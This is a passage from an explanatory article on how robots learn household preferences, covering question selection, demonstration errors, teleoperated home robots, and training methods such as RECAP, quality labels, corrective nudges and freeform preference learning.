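The robot can also decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the time it takes to answer, and subtract it from the information gain. They prove that the robot should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. In the table above, one answer to the second question makes the robot 96% sure of one explanation. Asking it again would add only 0.15 bits, so with a penalty of 0.2 bits the robot would stop. But information gain doesn't measure how harmful a mistake would be, so the robot would stop at the same point whether the remaining 4% meant a slightly long route or coffee on a keyboard.

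### Aiming comparisons at the neglected feature

A robot that starts from demonstrations also starts with their errors. If the person didn't attend to the laptop, the robot may wrongly believe that it doesn't matter, and it then needs several questions just to undo that belief. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu use ASQ's diagnosis to correct the robot's belief before it asks anything:

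- For features that the person attended to, the robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations.
- For underspecified features, it forgets what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes that the weight is close to zero.

Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the underspecified features, so the information-gain rule picks questions about them without further instructions.

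In simulations with one or two neglected features, the corrected belief led to 13.0% more reward than the standard approach after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. If the robot wrongly decided that a feature was underspecified, it discarded good evidence and did worse until answers to its questions replaced that evidence.

Twelve people then answered ten comparisons per task, with and without the corrected belief, and with and without a sentence naming the uncertain feature. The correction and the sentence each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest (p = 0.002). The sentence also cut the average workload score from about 25 to about 17 out of 100. As in the earlier study, the robot always knew the right feature. The participants gave no demonstrations, and the robot started from flawed ones given by a simulated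 person.

Telling people what to focus on has a drawback. If they compare two paths only by distance from the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters relative to keeping the mug upright. In the simulations with one neglected feature, robots that named it improved quickly and then got worse as they asked more questions. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. A robot could name the feature in its first few questions and then ask people to consider everything, but nobody has tested when it should switch.

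People who compared paths reported much less physical demand than people who guided the arm, averaging 3.8 points versus 31.7 (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, which wasn't a significant difference. The demonstration ratings came from a separate group, the people in the ASQ study who had heard the feature named.

### How many questions will people answer?

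Recent studies give a rough idea of how many questions people can answer in a session. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, each participant answered 80 comparisons. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (2025), people answered 25 questions on each of three displays in about an hour, including the questionnaires. *CRED* (2026) asked only six questions per task. It also designs the scene in which the robot asks each question, and its participants found the questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding.

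The burden can be much heavier for the people who might need a household robot most. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot helping to prepare a meal and gave feedback on its speed, its distance from them and how often it notified them.

| How people gave feedback | Average time | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 minutes 10 seconds | Yes |
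| Speaking or typing freely | 6 minutes 16 seconds | Yes |
| Comparing pairs | 30 minutes, when the researchers stopped them | About 41 of 153 comparisons |

The 153 comparisons, which covered every pair of settings, caused severe fatigue, but a robot that chose its questions would need far fewer. At the participants' pace of about 44 seconds each, ten comparisons would take over seven minutes, slightly longer than free feedback.

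All these studies set the number of questions or the time limit in advance, so they show what volunteers will do in an experiment, but not when someone at home would lose patience.

Timing may matter as much as the number of questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings while tidying up. Some liked answering as they worked, because it felt like conversation and they didn't have to remember anything later. Others found it disruptive, and one had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first. One person wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. Another was annoyed that the robot said it had remembered the answer without saying what it had remembered.

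## Robots now working in homes

In the studies so far, a robot inferred a reward function from a person's behaviour and then used it to plan. Of the best-documented robots to reach homes by late 2026, some have a person steering them remotely. Others run a policy that engineers trained mainly to imitate demonstrations, and people take over when it fails. Neither approach requires the robot to infer what a household wants, although some newer methods bring back parts of reward learning.

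### Who is steering?

In San Francisco, a startup called Tau Robotics sends humanoid robots to clean people's homes. ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) reported in July that the service cost $30 an hour and was open to selected applicants. In October, the Reuters journalist Nathan Frandino wrote in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that the company is betting that humanoids can cope with the clutter of real homes, where earlier automation struggled.

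*San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) describes a service that usually sends two robots per visit. A person operates each robot from a central location with help from AI. The operator can work out what a resident means by a tidy desk, so the robot needs no reward function of its own. Recordings of people steering robots are common training data for imitation policies, so a service like this could supply the demonstrations for a more autonomous successor.

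In China, the company GigaAI unveiled a household humanoid called SeeLight S1 in May 2026, and the first 100 robots went into household testing. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes two of them at work in a model apartment in Wuhan, where they had trained for just under a month. One heated chicken and served breakfast in under eight minutes, while the other took clothes from a dryer, folded them and put them away. GigaAI planned to open trials to ordinary households, including some with children or elderly residents, in the third quarter of the year.

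People can give the S1 robot spoken commands, and one of its developers says that it keeps learning through use. Shen and Du give no figures on how often people take over, and don't explain how a resident's correction would change what the robot does next time. They cite complaints from people who had tried robot housekeeping services that tidying four books could take more than five minutes, folding one garment often took over ten, and a robot sometimes spilled water when it reached for a mug.

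A robot running a model from the company Physical Intelligence worked on its own 92% of the time at a commercial laundry, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At that rate, people would have to step in for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. They could well have to step in for a larger share of the time in a home, which has more kinds of object and fewer repeated tasks than a laundry.

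### Copying the wrong cue

Physical Intelligence has published unusually detailed papers on how it trains its robots. Its models are vision-language-action models. Each is a large neural network that takes in camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction, and outputs motor commands. Engineers start from a network already trained on text and images from the web, then train it on recordings of robots at work. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, give the usual training goal, which is to maximise the average of

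log π(a | o, ℓ)

over the recordings. Here a is a short run of actions that the demonstrator took, o is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded, and ℓ is the instruction. The score goes up whenever the policy π gives the demonstrated actions a higher probability, whatever the demonstrator's reason for them.

This leaves much the same ambiguity as before. Suppose a company records people carrying mugs across tables in many homes. One policy learns to curve round the laptop, and another round the middle of the table. Each policy gives a probability of 0.95 to the path that matches its cue and 0.05 to the alternative. The table lists their average training loss, which is the negative of the score above.

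| Share of demonstrations with the laptop away from the middle | Loss if the policy follows the laptop | Loss if it follows the middle of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 1.52 |

If the laptop is always in the middle during training, the training data doesn't favor either policy. When somebody later moves the laptop, a robot following one of the policies will carry the coffee over the keyboard.

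A robot with an explicit reward function can make the same mistake, but its designer can look up the weight on closeness to the laptop. A network with billions of parameters has no such number, so the designer has to move the laptop and watch what the robot does. π0.5 also sends its motor commands directly to simple controllers, without any trajectory planning or collision detection that might catch the error.

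The policy can also learn to ignore the instruction. If the robots in the recordings always do the same thing in a given scene, the policy can predict the actions from the scene alone. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *π0.7* with a table-clearing task. In all their recordings, rubbish went into the rubbish bin and dishes went into a tub. They then asked the robot to put the rubbish in the tub and the dishes in the bin. In a similar test, they asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when it had only seen food go the other way. Their new model followed these reversed instructions much better than the company's earlier models.

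### From three training homes to 104

Training on data from more varied homes should make it harder for a policy to rely on the wrong cue, for the same reason that varied scenes narrow down a reward function. Black and colleagues measured how much this variety helps. They recorded about 400 hours of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes, then trained versions of π0.5 on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Every version was trained on the same number of different samples, so versions trained on more locations had fewer samples from each.

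The researchers tested the versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed. Average performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the robot did about as well as one whose training had included the test homes.

The full model needed other training data besides the varied home recordings. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of its examples came from other sources, such as different kinds of robot, laboratory tasks and captioned images from the web. When Black and colleagues trained only on home recordings, performance was much worse, even when the recordings came from the test homes themselves.

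They also tested whether the robot followed spoken or written instructions. It faced five objects and had to move the one a person named, which was always the furthest away. A robot that ignored the instruction would pick the right object at most about 20% of the time. With more training locations, the robot more often chose the right object and more often placed it successfully. It improved more slowly with kinds of object it had never seen, such as a funnel or a pill bottle, and the web data made a large difference for these.

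The full model also worked in three real homes that were new to it, and did about as well there as in the mock rooms. It still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe. It also sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

The scores in these tests measure progress on a chore. For the dishes, the robot got one point for each of four items it picked up and another for each it put in the sink. Suppose one item is a good knife that the household always washes by hand. A robot that left the knife alone would score 6 out of 8, two points fewer than one that put it in the sink. Black and colleagues acknowledge that π0.5 handles only fairly simple prompts and suggest that more detailed labels on the training data could let it follow more complex preferences.

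### How takeovers become training data

A policy that only imitates can be no better than its demonstrations. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published a model that also learns from its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call the training method RECAP. It begins with a policy trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then adds demonstrations of the target task and repeats three steps:

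1. The robot attempts the task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. The engineers train a value function on all the recordings. This is a second network, which looks at the scene and the instruction and predicts how much reward the robot will still collect.
3. They use the value function to label the recorded actions as good or bad, and train the policy on all of them with these labels attached.

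This method uses a reward function that works for any task. The robot gets −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one. When an attempt is going well, the value V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left until success.

To label an action, the engineers calculate its advantage, which measures whether things went better than the value function had predicted:

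advantage = reward over the next N steps + V(after those steps) − V(now)

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt, and the value function predicts that it needs 300 more steps. Over the next 50 steps the robot straightens a sleeve, and the prediction falls to 200. The advantage is −50 − 200 + 300 = +50. If the robot had crumpled the sleeve and the prediction had risen to 320, the advantage would have been −50 − 320 + 300 = −70. Actions with an advantage above a threshold get the text label "Advantage: positive", and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy receives the label as part of its input, so it learns what both kinds of action look like. When the robot is in use, the engineers always set the label to positive.

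| Recording | What the value function learns from it | Label on the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the task | How long a skilled person takes | Positive at first, recalculated in later rounds |
| The robot's own attempt | How attempts like this one end | Positive or negative, depending on the advantage |
| Takeover by an expert | How an attempt ends after a correction | Always positive |

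The last row rests on the assumption that experts always correct the robot well. This is like setting β very high for takeovers alone in the noisily rational model. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts vary in quality, that taking over disrupts the task, and that corrections can't improve subtle qualities such as speed. They therefore use takeovers to fix large mistakes and let the robot work out the finer details through its own practice.

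In earlier methods, a push changed the weights of a reward function, which then applied to every later plan, whereas a takeover in RECAP adds an example of good motion but leaves the reward function as it was. Suppose an expert steers the mug round the laptop, and on another attempt the robot carries it straight over the keyboard without spilling. If people mark both attempts as successes, the direct path earns more reward because each step subtracts one point. A direct path of 100 steps totals −100, while a detour of 130 steps totals −130. The robot would learn to protect the laptop reliably only if the people marking the attempts counted a pass over the keyboard as a failure.

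### How much practice helped

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% for every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

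The amount of practice was modest for robot learning but large for a household. For T-shirts and shorts, each of two rounds used 300 attempts with no takeovers, and throughput rose 50% overall. For boxes, each round used 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with takeovers. Throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its starting level after the second.

In the experiment closest to teaching a preference, the researchers counted an attempt to fold a shirt as a success only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. They began every attempt with the shirt laid out in a way that often led the robot to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without any takeovers or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. So RECAP can teach a policy a particular way of doing a chore if somebody includes it in the definition of success.

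The researchers had already decided that the collar mattered, so the robot did not have to infer it. A family with its own way of folding shirts would have to judge 1,200 attempts in the same way. At the full 200 seconds allowed per attempt, that would be about 67 hours of folding. People also had to reset the scene between attempts, and the engineers retrained the model in batches, so the robot couldn't learn immediately from a single complaint.

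### Quality labels and spoken coaching

Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026. It is the newest model named in the list of releases by Physical Intelligence, which in October also began letting outside developers fine-tune its latest models (train them further on their own data) and run them on their own robots. The training data for π0.7 include failed attempts, takeovers, and recordings of π∗0.6 practising. Simply mixing these together would teach the policy an average of good and bad behaviour. Ai and colleagues therefore attach three labels to the recordings:

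- how long the attempt took;
- how good it was, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the attempt.

When the robot works, the engineers use labels to ask for a quality of 5, no mistakes and a fairly high speed. With these labels, one general model matched the success rates of the separate π∗0.6 models on laundry, espresso and boxes, and sometimes worked faster. When Ai and colleagues left the labels out, the model did worse on all of these tasks.

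Quality labels partly solve the problem of not knowing which demonstrations contain mistakes, because human annotators mark the poor attempts directly. But the annotators' standard for a 5 then applies to every household, including one that would be happy with a quick, slightly crumpled pile of towels.

People can also correct π0.7 by talking to it. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes a robot asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only the overall instruction, the robot made a few false starts and completed part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the task step by step. After several coached attempts, the engineers used the person's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step, and the robot could then load the air fryer without a coach.

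This is a far more natural way for a resident to teach a robot than steering its arms by remote control, but it still teaches only a sequence of steps for one job. If the person says "put the mug on the left", the robot can do that without learning whether the reason was the laptop, their left-handed partner or a wobbly table.

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced the large imitation policy with a general vision-language model from OpenAI, which controlled a humanoid by choosing from a small library of skills, such as walking, grasping, placing and opening a drawer. The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen and built a virtual copy of it. When a person later said they had forgotten their medicine, the robot used its stored images to find the right drawer and brought them the medicine. The team did no training specific to that kitchen. A system like this is less likely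 to copy a habit from its demonstrations. But when a request is vague, it relies on the model's general assumptions about what people want, which carries the risks already described for unusual households.

### A nudge without retraining

MIT News' *Robotic helper making mistakes?* describes a way to redirect a robot's trained policy while it is working, without collecting new data or retraining a network. Felix Yanwei Wang and colleagues at MIT and NVIDIA developed the method. If the robot reaches for the wrong bowl, a resident can point to an object in its camera view, trace a path on the screen or push its arm. The robot then searches the motions it has already learned for the one closest to what the person seems to want.

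The robot combines the person's push with the motions it has learned will work, because following the push alone could take it outside those motions. It might reach the right box on a shelf but knock down the books beside it. A simplified version multiplies two numbers for each path: the probability that the policy gives it, and a factor that shrinks as d, the path's distance from where the person pushed the arm, increases. Suppose the person pushes the mug sideways, towards path B from the first mug example.

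| Path | Probability before the push | Distance d | Factor e^−d | Probability after the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (over the laptop) | 0.80 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| B (person's side) | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| C (far side) | 0.05 | 4.0 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Through the fruit bowl | 0 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0 |

The path through the fruit bowl is closest to the push, but its probability stays at zero because the policy never learned to move that way. This also limits what a person can ask for. If none of the training data had shown the arm going around a laptop, path B would start at zero too, and no amount of pushing would select it.

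In simulations and with a real arm in a toy kitchen, the method's success rate was 21% higher than that of an alternative that didn't use people's corrections. Success meant doing what the person was asking for at that moment, which is closer to a personal preference than a fixed scoring sheet is. But the corrections don't change the policy, so the next morning path A has a probability of 0.80 again. Wang suggests that a robot could record the nudges and use them in later training, so that it picks the right bowl without help the next day. Training on those recordings as ordinary demonstrations would bring back the earlier ambiguity, because they would show which motion the person chose but not why.

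### Preferences in people's own terms

In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) learn rewards from people and use them to train a policy. Their method, FPL, starts by having people compare two recorded attempts. People can name the qualities they care about, such as speed, hygiene or carefulness, and choose the better attempt on each, not just the better attempt overall.

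Separate judgments are easiest to justify when an attempt is good in one way and bad in another. In one task, a robot had to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. Suppose that in one attempt it moves the toast safely but uses its gripper fingers, and in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. If ten people compare the two and five prefer each attempt overall, a reward model trained on their answers will score the attempts equally. But nine of the ten might agree that using the spatula was more hygienic, and nine that the attempt with the fingers was more careful.

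A single neural network learns all these rewards. It takes an attempt and the name of a quality and outputs a score. The engineers fit the scores to people's answers with the noisily rational model, as in the earlier comparison-based methods. In the toast example, a nine-to-one split puts the spatula attempt ahead by ln 9, or about 2.2, on hygiene, and puts the other attempt ahead by the same amount on carefulness. Because the qualities are named in ordinary language, the network can also learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

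The policy then learns to imitate each attempt, with that attempt's scores included in its input. The training data pairs clumsy attempts with low scores for carefulness and gentle ones with high scores. At run time, a person specifies the scores they want. This resembles the positive label in π∗0.6, except that the scores cover many separate qualities instead of one measure of progress.

Torne and colleagues tested FPL on a real Franka arm that put a cube in a chosen bowl, folded shorts, plated toast and set a table. FPL beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points, with 20 trials per method on each task. Robots that learned only from success or failure put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates.

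FPL's advantage was less consistent in simulation. When a simulated robot had to sort two objects into containers, FPL succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for a method that used the same number of overall comparisons. That difference was within the margin of error. FPL had a clearer advantage when the robot had to combine two qualities. The demonstrations included fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on a right peg. When asked for fast placements on the right peg, FPL produced placements faster than any demonstrated on that side.

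People named their own criteria for comparing the robot's attempts. For the toast task, they compared 295 pairs of attempts and made over 1,477 separate judgments under 41 criterion names. Each judgment took about half as long as a single overall comparison, because people watched the videos once and then answered several questions. Their standards also changed as the robot improved. When the robot folded shorts, they first judged whether it had made each fold at all, and later judged wrinkles and alignment.

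FPL learns features that people have named and measures how well each attempt does on them. It doesn't infer how a particular person would trade one feature off against another. Somebody has to choose the target scores, and Torne and colleagues list automating this choice as future work. The policy accepts only the qualities that engineers selected for its training, so a resident could ask it to be slower and more careful, but could not add "keep water away from my grandmother's bowl" without retraining it.

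The annotators were also judging a laboratory robot, and nobody has yet tested whether FPL can learn what a particular household wants. A suitable test would use two homes with conflicting rules, such as one that keeps mugs away from the laptop and one that keeps them away from the bowl. Residents would teach robots that start with the same policy, and researchers would then rearrange the tables and score each robot by its household's rule. A robot that learned nothing from the residents and always kept mugs away from the laptop would follow the rule in only one home, even if it delivered every mug in both.
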